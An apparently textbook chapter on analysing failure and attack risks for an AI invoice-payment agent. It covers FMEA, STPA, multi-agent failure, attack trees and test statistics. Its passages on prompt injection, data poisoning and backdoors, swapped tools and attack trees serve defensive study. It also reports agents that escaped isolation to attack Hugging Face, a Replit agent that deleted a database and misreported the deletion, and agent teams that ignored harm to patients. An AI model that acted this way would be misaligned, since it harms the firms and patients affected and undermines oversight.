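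Each rating in this example stands for a definite amount, so the ranking can be checked against the expected loss. Decimal point errors occur 100 times a year, and one in 100 gets through at a cost of $100,000, so the expected loss is $100,000 a year. Double payments occur 1,000 times a year, and one in ten gets through at a cost of $1,000, which also comes to $100,000 a year. Payments to old accounts cost $10,000 a year and the wrong exchange rate $1 million. The exchange rate is by far the most expensive problem, yet it shares last place in the ranking with payments to old accounts, which cost a hundredth as much.

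This happens because every two steps on these scales multiply the underlying quantity by ten. The ratings are logarithms, and multiplying the quantities behind logarithms means *adding* the logarithms. With severity $S$, occurrence $O$ and detection $D$, the scales in the example give

$$\text{expected yearly loss} = 10^{(S+O+D-9)/2} \text{ dollars}$$

The ratings add up to 21 for the exchange rate error and 19 for the decimal point error, which ranks the two correctly. Multiplication favours failure modes with similar ratings, because for a given sum the product is largest when all three are equal. A failure mode rated 7, 7 and 7 would have the same expected loss as the exchange rate error but an RPN of 343 instead of 180.

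The RPN therefore tends to understate failures that are rare, severe and hard to detect, the kind people worry about most with advanced AI. Touzet and colleagues apply FMECA to the example of deceptive alignment, in which a model's training rewards it for tricking its human reviewers. They rate the severity as catastrophic, the occurrence as low but not zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low, and conclude that the "extreme criticality score" justifies a large investment. The investment may well be justified, but an RPN would be a weak argument for it, because ratings of 10, 2 and 10 give 200, less than the 216 of a failure mode rated 6 on every scale.

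Many teams do not attach quantities to their ratings. An 8 then means only "worse than a 7", without showing how much worse, so the product of three such ratings has no clear meaning.

A *risk matrix* is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, and the colour of each cell shows the priority of the risks in it. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, because very different risks land in the same cell. A matrix can also give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. For example, a matrix with two rows and two columns might be divided at a 50% probability and a $50,000 loss. A 40% chance of losing $40,000 is low on both scales and is rated green. A 60% chance of losing $10,000 is high on one scale and is rated amber,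 although its expected loss is $6,000, compared with $16,000 for the first risk. Cox showed that when more frequent risks tend to be milder, as is common, a matrix can be "worse than useless", meaning that random choices would do better.

Defenders of matrices reply that nobody should use them for fine comparisons. A matrix helps people with different backgrounds discuss the same risks and separate the obviously serious from the obviously trivial, often when no one has the data for anything better. The British government still uses one in its National Risk Register to compare pandemics with cyberattacks, as Touzet and colleagues note. To improve matrices, Levine (2012) recommended logarithmic scales, and Duijm (2015) suggested plotting risks on continuous scales instead of sorting them into cells. In 2019, the American and German associations of the car industry, a heavy user of FMEA, replaced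 the RPN in their joint handbook with a table that assigns a priority to each combination of ratings and gives severity the most weight.

The defence justifies using the scores for a first sorting of a long list, but not for dividing a safety budget, which is how many organisations use them. Analysts who can't say what a rating of 6 means should not multiply it. If they can say that it means 100 failures a year, they already have a rough estimate and should write down the 100.

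### Adapting FMEA to AI

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, propose AI-FMEA, a version of FMEA for AI systems that places failures at four levels. Technical component failures include a model misreading an amount or a data service going down. Operational loop failures occur in the cycle in which an agent takes in information, decides and acts. For example, the agent may pick the wrong tool or retry a failed payment endlessly. Conduct failures are actions outside the agent's authority, such as paying a supplier that the firm has blocked. The last level covers failures in networks of agents and the organisations that run them. One incident can involve several levels, so they are best used as prompts for listing failures, not as separate categories.

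Their summary table lists twelve failure modes, each with typical causes, signs that would reveal it, and controls. The signs are the most useful addition. One failure mode is drift, in which the inputs gradually change until the model no longer handles them well. Drift may show up as errors on a fixed set of test cases. For example, the provider of the office agent could keep 200 old invoices whose correct amounts it knows and run them through the agent every night. Another failure mode is brittleness, which shows up when a harmless rewording changes the result.

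Pan and colleagues also count a right answer that follows from invalid reasoning as a failure, and stopping to ask a person when the evidence is incomplete as a success. This suits an agent that moves money. If the agent invents a purchase order and happens to pay the correct amount, it will pass an accuracy test, but the next order it invents may lead to a wrong payment. However, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge, a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, so checking the text can miss unsound reasoning.

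Unlike a classical FMEA worksheet, their table has no ratings for severity, occurrence or detection. This matters little, given the problems with RPNs and how often the data for honest ratings are missing. Pan and colleagues would use incident reports only to classify causes, not to calculate rates, because the reports seldom state how often the system was in use. But a team that uses the table still needs another way to decide what to fix first. It also has to make the entries more specific, since "unsafe actions" covers many failure modes.

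Some failures are hard to assign to any one part of a system. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. The action is wrong, but no single part appears to have failed, since the search returned a real document, the model reported it faithfully and the technician did as instructed.

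### Failures in which every part works

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents that happen even though each component does what its designers intended. One of her examples in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs during the descent, the movement most likely produced a brief signal from the sensors meant to detect the ground. Engineers knew that such signals were normal, but the software treated the signal as a landing, as its requirements specified, and shut down the engines too early.

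STPA treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst asks which instructions could be unsafe in which circumstances, rather than which part could break. Leveson and John Thomas set out four steps in their *STPA Handbook* (2018), and the office agent can illustrate them.

The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the system states that could lead to them. A building firm, for example, could lose money in such states as the agent sending a payment the firm does not owe, or the firm failing to pay what it owes.

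The next step is to draw a diagram of who controls what and what information each controller gets back. The provider controls the agent through updates and sees its logs. A clerk controls the agent by approving or stopping payments and sees the approval screen. The agent controls the payment tool and receives confirmations from the bank. The firm's manager controls the clerk, perhaps by setting a daily target for cleared invoices, and may learn only whether the clerk met it.

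The analyst then considers four ways in which each instruction in the diagram could be unsafe. The table lists them for the agent's instruction to pay.

| How the instruction could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't give it when it should | It never pays the electricity bill, because the bill came by post |
| The agent gives it when it shouldn't | It pays an invoice that the firm is disputing |
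| The timing or order is wrong | It pays for bricks before anyone has confirmed their delivery |
| It stops too soon or continues too long | It keeps making a monthly payment after the contract has ended |

In the final step, the analyst works out how each of these could happen. In the case of the disputed invoice, the site manager rang the supplier to complain about cracked bricks, and the supplier agreed to send a new invoice. The agent reads only mail, so it has no record of the dispute. It reads the old invoice correctly, the clerk sees a genuine invoice from a known supplier and approves it, and the payment tool sends the invoiced amount to the supplier's account. An FMEA of these parts would probably miss the problem because none of them malfunctioned. STPA reveals it because the diagram has no arrow from the site manager to the agent. The remedy is a button for marking an invoice as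 disputed, since a more accurate model would still have no record of the dispute.

According to the SEC, one part of Knight's order system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the router. Staff could watch the growing positions on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not show the limits or connect to anything that could stop the orders. Staff also misunderstood the state of the system, which led them to give an unsafe instruction to remove the new code from the seven correctly updated servers. These problems would have remained even if the technician had updated all eight servers, and another fault could have exposed them.

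STPA doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is, so ranking its output takes further work. It also depends heavily on the diagram. An analyst who leaves the manager's daily target out of it won't find the scenario in which a clerk approves 300 payments unread to meet that target. STPA doesn't help much with the inside of a neural network either, because nobody can draw the control loops there. For AI, Touzet and colleagues give the example of a company's release process, in which an automated policy check lets through a disguised request for dangerous biological instructions and the human override comes too late. This is a reasonable use of STPA, but the policy check failed, so FMEA could have found much of the scenario as well. STPA is worth the extra effort mainly where several people and programs share control.

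### Teams of agents

Control is especially easy to lose when several AI agents share a task. Suppose the provider replaces the office agent with three agents built on the same model. One reads invoices, another checks them against purchase orders and a third pays them. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes six failure modes for multi-agent teams run by a single organisation.

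An error can *cascade* if the checker starts from the reader's wrong amount. *Communication* can break down if the reader's summary leaves out the line that says "already paid". Agents built on similar models can share a weakness, so the checker may misread an odd invoice the same way the reader did, which Reid and colleagues call *monoculture collapse*. *Conformity bias* may lead the checker to agree with the reader instead of judging independently. An agent may also act on *wrong assumptions about what the others know*, such as when the payer wrongly assumes the checker has seen the contract. Agents with different goals can also produce a poor result together. If the payer tries to avoid late fees and the checker tries to avoid errors, they may send an invoice back and forth until the supplier stops delivering.

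The study describes what could happen but doesn't measure how often it does. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) measured something close to a seventh failure mode, the diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. They gave the same programming tasks to single agents and to teams of one project manager and eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same Anthropic model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The goals were to catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

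The two goals were incompatible by design. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. The budget allowed the program to treat at most 14 patients, half the number with sepsis, so the experiment measured which goal the agents gave up. Teams gave up safety far more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

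To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program as a whole. When they noticed harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as someone else's concern. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that this behaviour accounts for a substantial part of the gap. They also point out that it can be reasonable for each agent, since developers train agents to stay within their instructions, and an agent that rewrites other agents' work uninvited can also do damage.

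Several obvious remedies were unreliable. Having agents review each other's work did not close the gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models. In the most reliable remedy, the project manager wrote a safety specification, and one programmer served as safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and permitted to change any file. This brought teams back to the level of single agents, including in their worst runs.

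These results come from artificial tasks that forced a choice between two incompatible goals, and a paying customer would rarely give an agent such goals without noticing. The size of the gap also varied unpredictably, with Mythos Preview showing the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another. This variation is a problem for the analyst because tests of a single agent do not show how a team built on the same model will behave. When listing failures, it therefore helps to ask who checks each property that the whole system must have, such as never paying an invoice twice, and whether they can fix what they find. A part-by-part review tends to skip this question. If the check is assigned to all the agents rather than to a specific one, the possible failure belongs on the list.

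### Starting from what the system can do

FMEA and STPA both start from a description of how the system should work, but a general-purpose model can do many things that no such description covers. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore start from the properties of the AI system itself. Their *aspect-oriented hazard analysis* sorts these into capabilities (what the system can do), domain knowledge (what it knows about) and affordances (the inputs, tools and surroundings through which it can act). A fourth category, impact domains, covers the people, institutions and parts of the natural world that could be harmed. The method divides each category into narrower ones, down to individual hazards.

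The analyst goes through the aspects with three techniques. In *bottleneck analysis*, the analyst takes one aspect at a time, imagines it at the highest level plausible for the system, and holds the rest fixed. For the office agent, the aspect might be its access to the mailbox. The provider added this access so the agent could read invoices, but the same connection may also let it send mail. An analyst who asked only how invoice payment could fail would miss that an agent able to write to suppliers can also accept a new price or promise an early payment, which may bind the firm.

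*Competence-incompetence analysis* is used to identify the harm that could follow if the system does something badly, and then the harm that could follow if it does something well. The dropped decimal point is an example of the first kind, and the fast, correct payments that leave a small firm short of cash are an example of the second. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that harms from competence are harder to predict, because accuracy tests don't cover them, and expect them to be larger. This is plausible for very capable systems but less obvious for an invoice agent in 2026, since a misread dose or amount can do serious damage even if the model isn't very capable.

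*Aspect interaction analysis* examines how combinations of a system's aspects could cause failures. The ability to read mail, knowledge of contract law and permission to make payments may each be harmless alone, but an agent with all three could settle a legal claim that the firm would have contested.

The approach deliberately favours breadth over depth. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. As a result, the approach can produce many vague hazards, and the entries at the lowest level of their classification are only illustrations. Analysts have to supply the hazards that matter for their own system, drawing on experts, lists from other fields and catalogues of AI risks.

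The best known of these catalogues is the MIT AI Risk Repository, which Slattery and colleagues launched in 2024 with 777 risks from 43 earlier lists. It classifies each risk by cause (whether a person or an AI system caused it, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after release) and by subject, with 23 subject areas in the first version. On average, the earlier lists each covered only about a third of these areas, and none covered all of them, so an analyst who uses a single list is likely to miss whole subject areas. The repository is a good source of questions, but its entries are too general to identify risks specific to one workplace. For example, an analyst might find over-reliance on AI there, but not the case of a clerk at one firm who has to clear 300 invoices before lunch.

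### Finding the gaps in a list

The methods overlap, but each has its own blind spots.

| Method | Where it starts | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA | The parts and how each can fail | Combinations of faults; harm with no failed part |
| AI-FMEA | Known failure modes of AI systems | Faults peculiar to one product |
| STPA | Who controls what, and with what information | People or programs missing from the diagram |
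| Aspect-oriented analysis | What the system can do, knows and can reach | Small faults in ordinary code |
| Risk catalogues | Harms that others have described | Local details; anything new |

Few organisations can apply all of them in full. For the office agent, it would be sensible to use FMEA for the payment and record tools, which have clear parts and concrete faults, and STPA for the approval process, where people and software share control. A day spent going through the agent's capabilities and a catalogue could then catch some of the failures both methods missed. If the provider moved to a team of agents, the STPA would be the first analysis to redo.

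No method can prove that a list of failures is complete, but one way to find gaps is to test it against failures that its authors did not use when they wrote it. A colleague could collect 30 incidents with similar products and count how many match an entry specific enough to have led someone to the problem. For Knight Capital's loss, "an update misses one server, and old code runs there" would count as a match, but "software error" would be too vague. The colleague should also do the matching, because authors tend to interpret their own entries too broadly.

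Another test borrows a method that biologists use to count fish. Two teams list failure modes separately, and the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of the total. If the teams find $n_1$ and $n_2$ failure modes, of which $m$ are on both lists, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If one team lists 40 failure modes, another lists 30, and 24 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24, or 50. The teams have found 46 between them, so about four are still missing. The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every failure mode is equally easy to find, and neither is quite true. Both teams will think of the decimal point, but they may both miss the site manager's phone call. Such shared habits increase the overlap and make the estimate too low. If 10 of the 24 shared entries came from a catalogue that both teams had read, the analyst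 could set those aside and apply the formula to the rest, which gives 30 × 20 / 14, or about 43. Adding back the 10 from the catalogue brings the total to about 53 and the number still missing to about seven, which is still better read as a minimum.

Once the system is in use, each new failure tests the list again. The provider can record whether the failure was already listed and, if not, which question would have found it. Knight had such an opportunity in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. According to the SEC, the firm fixed that problem but did not ask more broadly what else could send erroneous orders to the market, as its router did ten months later.

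## Listing the ways outsiders can attack

An attacker needs only one working route, so a list of attacks starts with the people who might carry them out. For each kind of attacker, the analyst writes down what that attacker wants, what they can reach, and where material they control enters the system.

### Attackers and what they can reach

A short table is enough to start with for the office agent. It leaves out dishonest staff, who are not outsiders.

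| Attacker | Aim | Starting access |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudster posing as a supplier | Money | Can email any customer |
| Real but dishonest supplier | Payment for goods never delivered | A known address and genuine past invoices |
| Data thief | Patients' records, contracts | Email, perhaps a stolen password |
| Extortionist | A ransom for letting a clinic work again | Email in large volumes, perhaps a stolen password |
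| Rival of the provider | The model, or the instructions that make it useful | An ordinary customer account |
| Intruder at a company that makes add-on tools | Any of the above | Code that already runs inside the system |

Attackers' aims are mostly obvious, but their access varies between sectors. A building firm often deals with new suppliers, so a stranger's invoice looks normal. A clinic can't refuse letters from hospitals. A software team with a public bug tracker lets anyone submit text that its agent reads. A horizontal analysis can use one set of attackers for all customers, but it needs a separate assessment of the attackers' access for each sector.

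*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also classifies attackers by how much they know. A *white-box* attacker knows everything about the model, while a *black-box* attacker can do little more than use it as a customer would. Secrecy gives the office agent little protection, because a fraudster can subscribe as a small building firm and practise on their own copy of the agent before writing to anyone else's. An attack that works on that copy may also work on hundreds of other deployments. Some attacks developed on openly released models also work on closed ones, so an attacker may not even need a subscription.

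### Where untrusted material enters

A *trust boundary* is a point where data from someone the firm has no reason to trust reaches a part of the system that acts on it. A data flow diagram helps find these points.

```
A  Training data --> Model ----+
B  Incoming mail --------------+
C  Supplier records -----------+--> Agent --> Approval screen --> Payment tool --> Bank
D  Requests from staff --------+      |
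E  Tools from other makers ----+      +--> Supplier records, outgoing mail
```

Untrusted material can enter at every lettered point. If the provider collected training data from the web (A), strangers wrote much of it. Anyone can send mail and attachments (B). Staff are mostly trustworthy, but their requests (D) may include text copied from elsewhere. A tool from another maker (E), such as a currency converter, returns text that the agent reads, and its code can change after installation.

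Outsiders can alter the supplier records (C), even though the firm keeps them, because the agent updates them from the mail. If an email on Monday contains a false account number, the agent can read that number on Friday as the firm's own data, with nothing to mark it as a stranger's claim.

An analyst who marked only the inputs would miss two more weak points on the output side. The first is the approval screen. If it shows the agent's own summary of an invoice, an attacker who fools the agent also controls what the clerk sees. It would be safer to show the original invoice next to the account number on record. The second is the display of the agent's replies. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 96 reported incidents with AI agents as offline simulations. In four of the attacks they studied, the product's interface automatically loaded an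 image that the agent's reply referred to, and loading it sent private data to the attacker.

### The main classes of attack

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the property the victim loses. *Integrity* means the system does what its owner intends, *availability* means people can use it when they need it, and *privacy* means restricted information stays restricted. For generative models, they add *misuse*, in which a user gets around the restrictions on what the model may produce. The table lists the main classes that matter for the office agent.

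| Class | Stage | Access the attacker needs | Property lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion: altering an input to cause an error | Use | Control of the input, or repeated queries to the model | Integrity |
| Data poisoning | Training | Control of part of the training data | Mostly integrity or availability |
| Indirect prompt injection | Use | Control of something the system reads | Integrity, availability or privacy |
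| Extraction of data or of the model | Use | Repeated queries to the model | Privacy |
| Compromise of a supplier or tool | Any | Control of a model, data source or tool that others install | Any |

*Evasion* has been studied for a long time. The best-known cases are in image recognition, where small changes to a stop sign made a model classify it as a speed limit sign. An attacker could also alter a scanned invoice so that the model reads a different amount from the one a clerk sees. But evasion is probably a minor worry for an invoice agent, because a fraudster can more easily send a fake invoice that looks the same to the model and the clerk.

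*Poisoning* a model's training data happens long before the harm it causes. Publishers of training datasets sometimes supply only a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and replace their content. Poisoning can create a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning and further safety training. Ordinary tests are nearly useless for detecting a well-made backdoor, because the model behaves normally until someone supplies the trigger.

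In *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material the system reads, such as an email to the office agent. This works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare it with SQL injection, in which a website passes a visitor's text to its database, which runs it as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text separately. The office agent's provider can label an email as data, but the model still has to interpret the label and the email together.

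*Extraction* can target the training data, the model's internal numbers or the text the model receives during use, including its standing instructions. Stealing the model is often only a first step, because an attacker can use the copy to prepare white-box attacks. According to SC Media, the security organisation OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover the standing instructions, and not to store passwords in them.

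In a *supply-chain* attack, the victim voluntarily installs the attacker's material. Vassilev and colleagues cover poisoned models and data but leave conventional attacks on software and networks to older security taxonomies. The office agent's customers need both kinds of taxonomy, because a thief can steal a clerk's password without knowing that the firm uses AI.

### How the published lists differ

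Besides NIST's taxonomy, an analyst can use several other lists, including ATLAS, from the US nonprofit MITRE, which covers whole campaigns. Its July 2026 release, available as a data file (MITRE, 2026), has 16 *tactics*, the aims an attacker may have along the way, from reconnaissance to impact. Each tactic has *techniques*, the specific means of achieving it. A fraudster might first learn which firms use the office agent (reconnaissance), then open a bank account and an email address (resource development), get a message into the agent's mailbox (initial access), and divert a payment (impact). NIST's classes mostly concern the last two steps. The earlier steps matter to a defender because some leave traces before any money is taken.

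MITRE also grades each technique by the strength of the evidence for it. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The higher grades are "demonstrated" and "realized". The grades help with sorting techniques, but one that is only feasible today may be in use next year, while the office agent might still be on the market.

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, publishes a top-ten list for applications built on language models, which treats the model as a component, and another for agents, which treats the model as something that acts. OWASP (2026) updated the first list in August, and the second dates from December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces entries such as goal hijack, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, and memory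 poisoning. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* illustrates tool misuse with an invoice-processing agent that an attacker tricks into emailing sensitive documents to outsiders.

| List | What an entry describes | Faults with no attacker | Good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | A class of attack on an AI model or system | Left out | Checking that no class is missing |
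| MITRE ATLAS | A step in an attacker's campaign | Left out | Tracing an attack from preparation to harm |
| OWASP, language models | A weakness of an application | Included | Reviewing a design |
| OWASP, agents | A weakness of a system that acts | Included | Reviewing permissions, tools and memory |

The lists overlap heavily. For example, NIST classifies an email that redirects a payment as both an indirect prompt injection and an integrity violation. The same email falls under prompt injection and excessive agency on OWASP's first list, and under goal hijack and tool misuse on its second. An analyst who pastes all the lists together will count the same attack several times.

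OWASP's ranking also needs careful interpretation because it depends more on opinion than on recorded incidents. In the 2026 edition, a vote of practitioners counted for three quarters of the ranking and data on past incidents for one quarter, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The data came from 7,714 entries in public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection won the vote but would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP says this is because security teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach the databases.

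That may be right, but the count would be the same if few attackers were trying or if most victims didn't report attacks. Vulnerability databases mainly record flaws in widely used products, so an injection that works against one firm's agent may never be listed. The ranking is a reasonable guide to what security staff worry about, but the provider of the office agent can't use it to determine which attack is most likely.

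### An attack tree for a misdirected payment

An *attack tree* shows what has to go right for the attacker, whereas a taxonomy only lists kinds of attack. The security engineer Bruce Schneier popularised the method in 1999. The tree starts from the attacker's goal and breaks it down into conditions. The attacker needs every condition at an AND branch, but only one at an OR branch. In the tree below, the attacker wants a firm to pay the wrong account.

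```
The firm pays the wrong account
  AND  The bank's check of the account name does not stop the payment
  AND  One of these happens:

    OR  The agent puts the attacker's account in a supplier's record
          AND  The agent acts on a forged notice of new bank details,
               hidden instructions, a tampered add-on or a backdoor
          AND  The record tool accepts the change without a call to the supplier

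    OR  The agent pays an account that is not on record
          AND  The agent acts on hidden instructions, a tampered add-on
               or a backdoor
          AND  The payment tool accepts the account
          AND  The clerk approves the payment

    OR  The attacker orders the payment with a stolen password
```

The tree contains eight routes: four through the supplier's record, three through an account not on record, and one through the stolen password. The clerk does not appear in the first branch because they have no reason to object to an invoice that matches the firm's records.

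If the provider changes the payment tool so that the agent can pay only accounts on record, three routes close, but an attacker can then target the record. If the firm also has to confirm new bank details by phone, using a number it already holds, four more routes close. Neither change requires a model that is harder to fool. The only remaining route is the stolen password, which ordinary security measures such as a second login step deal with.

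The bank's check may not be the best place to invest, even though it appears in all eight routes, because neither the firm nor the provider controls it and it may not cover payments abroad.

MITRE looks for similar shared conditions in real attacks. After incidents with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight, its analysts mapped the attackers' steps to ATLAS. Sundar (2026) reports in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* that the analysts used this mapping to identify "chokepoint" techniques on which attackers rely. A defence at a chokepoint is more useful than one that blocks a single route because, like the limit on the payment tool, it can block several routes at once.

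### Attacks that need a mistake

Two conditions in the tree are the makers' mistakes: a record tool that accepts new bank details without confirmation, and a payment tool that accepts any account. Neither does much harm by itself. The FMEA in the previous section used an invented figure of $10,000 for each loss from outdated supplier records. An attacker who exploits poor control of the same records could cause a far larger loss, because the attacker can wait for the largest unpaid invoice and will not return the money.

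An analyst who lists errors and attacks separately can therefore misjudge both, and neither list will show the two combined. In the error list, the analyst understates the severity by assuming that errors cause harm only through bad luck. The attack list may include "forged notice of new bank details", but the analyst may understate its likelihood by assuming that somebody checks such notices.

Wang and colleagues tested one such combination. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets them call tools published by others. In the attack, a user approves a harmless tool, and its maker later changes it. When the simulated system stored only the name of the approved tool, harm followed in 15 of 16 sessions. When it compared a digital fingerprint of the tool's description at every call, harm followed in none of 16. The attacker made the same change in both cases, so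 the difference came from a design mistake in the approval check.

Neither an error analysis nor NIST's taxonomy would easily have produced this entry. An approval check that relies on names works as long as nobody is dishonest, and Vassilev and colleagues explicitly exclude design flaws that cause failures without an attacker. OWASP's category of excessive agency comes closer because it covers agents with more functions, permissions or freedom than they need, whether the damage occurs because the model makes a mistake or because someone manipulates it.

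A practical way to find combinations is to go back through the error list and ask who would profit from knowing about each error and whether they could trigger it on purpose. If the agent drops the decimal point in one unusual number format, a dishonest supplier can use that format on every invoice, so the error no longer depends on chance. If the agent converts a foreign currency at an old exchange rate, a supplier who notices can bill in that currency until someone corrects the rate.

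### What incidents add

Wang and colleagues collected 253 reports of incidents with agents from January 2025 to October 2026 and kept 199 for analysis. In 89 of these, researchers demonstrated an attack on a product, and 76 of the 89 were prompt injections. Another 72 caused harm in real use. Of those, 62 had no attacker, and only two were prompt injections. The remaining 38 came from developers' own evaluations and reports of attack campaigns.

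Prompt injection may still matter, because the catalogue counts only public reports, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers look for prompt injection and publish what they find, whereas a firm that has lost money to a fraudster has good reasons to say nothing. A deleted database is also easier to notice than a stolen document. Even the public reports need checking, and Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of the 253. In one case, an AI agent was blamed in headlines for deleting a season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

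An attack list built from research papers will be lopsided. In the rebuilt incidents, malicious or altered components caused harm more often than injected text did, for all five main models in the study. One reason is that the user has asked for the component, so an agent that has learned to distrust instructions in an email may still follow the setup steps of a tool its user wants to install. The office agent's third-party tools therefore deserve at least as much attention as its mailbox.

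Ten of the 199 incidents involved payments or trading. Untrusted instructions were the main cause of four. Another four came from *unchecked authority*, meaning that an agent took a high-impact action without the limit or confirmation that a human process would have required. Some remedies, such as a payment limit, work for both kinds of incident, whether the payment results from fraud or a misunderstanding.

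Incidents can also show that a category points to the wrong remedy. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted the database that a customer's live service used, although the user had forbidden changes. Sotiropoulos and colleagues give the case as an example of "rogue agents", alongside misalignment and concealment. Wang and colleagues recreated it with a simpler cause, software tests that used the same database as the live site. Current models wiped the data in about half of the sessions with the shared database, and in none of the 15 sessions where the tests used a temporary one. This doesn't exclude a fault in the original model, which also misreported what it had done, but separating the two databases would have protected the customer's data either way.

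Other incidents involved autonomous AI agents, which the table of attackers leaves out. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents in environments it had meant to isolate. Some agents had impossible tasks, looked for a way to cheat and found a way to reach one another. According to Wang and colleagues, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. No person had directed the attack. Hugging Face reported that the intruder had reached internal datasets and credentials.

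Like the cases Anthropic disclosed, this counts as mis-programming. An analyst at Hugging Face who began with motives would have struggled to predict it, because no one stood to gain from it. The office agent's customers could face smaller versions of this problem. A supplier's agent, told to get an invoice paid quickly, might try anything the clinic's agent responds to. A complete table of attackers therefore needs a row for other people's agents that lists the access their owners gave them and doesn't assume a financial motive.

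### Why the list stays open

The published lists are still growing fast. In September 2025, ATLAS contained 66 techniques and 46 narrower sub-techniques, 112 in total. In 2026, the training organisation EC-Council counted 170, apparently including sub-techniques, which is about 50% more. Some of the growth comes from more people contributing rather than from new attacks. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) attribute more than 45 additions to one project with banks, software companies and others, and say that MITRE now updates ATLAS every month. MITRE also added AI-related techniques to ATT&CK, its much larger list of conventional cyberattacks, in October 2026, according to its *Updates* (2026).

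More contributors won't complete the list, because attackers also change their methods in response to defences. Wang and colleagues tested a check that kept an agent away from web pages marked as off limits. When they put the same data at an unmarked address, one of the models fetched it in all three attempts. The check identified the forbidden action by its form, in this case a request to a marked address, so it missed the same action in a different form.

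There is also no proof that could show the list is complete. Some cryptographic methods have been mathematically proven secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used machine learning methods have no such proofs, so defenders adopt protections because they appear to work. The previous section's two-team estimate of missing entries can't account for attacks that nobody has invented yet, because neither team can find them.

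There are far more ways to fool the office agent than actions it can take. It can write records, send mail and order payments. An analyst can therefore add one entry for an outsider who controls everything the agent writes, by unknown means, and work out what the tools would still let that outsider do. This follows OWASP's advice to design the surrounding system assuming that attackers will eventually get past the model's defences.

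Suppose the payment tool pays only supplier accounts on record, the agent can't change those records, and the tool pays out at most $20,000 per firm per day. Then even an attack that nobody has thought of could cost a firm no more than $20,000 a day through the agent's payments, and the money would go to the firm's own suppliers. This limit holds only while the payment tool works as intended, so the list needs a separate entry for attacks on that tool. It also needs entries for the mail the agent can send and the records it can still change.

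## Estimating how often errors cause failures

After listing the possible failures, the analyst has to estimate how often each one will happen. For failures caused by mis-programming, the obvious method is to run the system many times and count them. But a good system produces few failures to count, and a test with no failures can be weaker evidence of reliability than it seems.

### What a clean test shows

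Suppose the provider gives the office agent $n$ invoices in a test, and it pays all of them correctly. If the agent gets each payment wrong with probability $p$, and the tests are independent of one another, the chance of such a clean run is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. The analyst looks for the rate at which its chance falls to 5%. Since $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05, this happens when $pn$ is about 3, or

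$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If $n$ tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 sets of $n$ tests would have no failures.

After 3,000 clean tests, the bound is one wrong payment in 1,000. The provider's customers make 2 million payments a year, so this bound allows up to 2,000 wrong ones. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show this. To lower the bound to two wrong payments a year, the provider would need 3 million clean tests, as many payments as its customers make in 18 months. If one of those tests failed, the bound would rise from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, or roughly three wrong payments a year.

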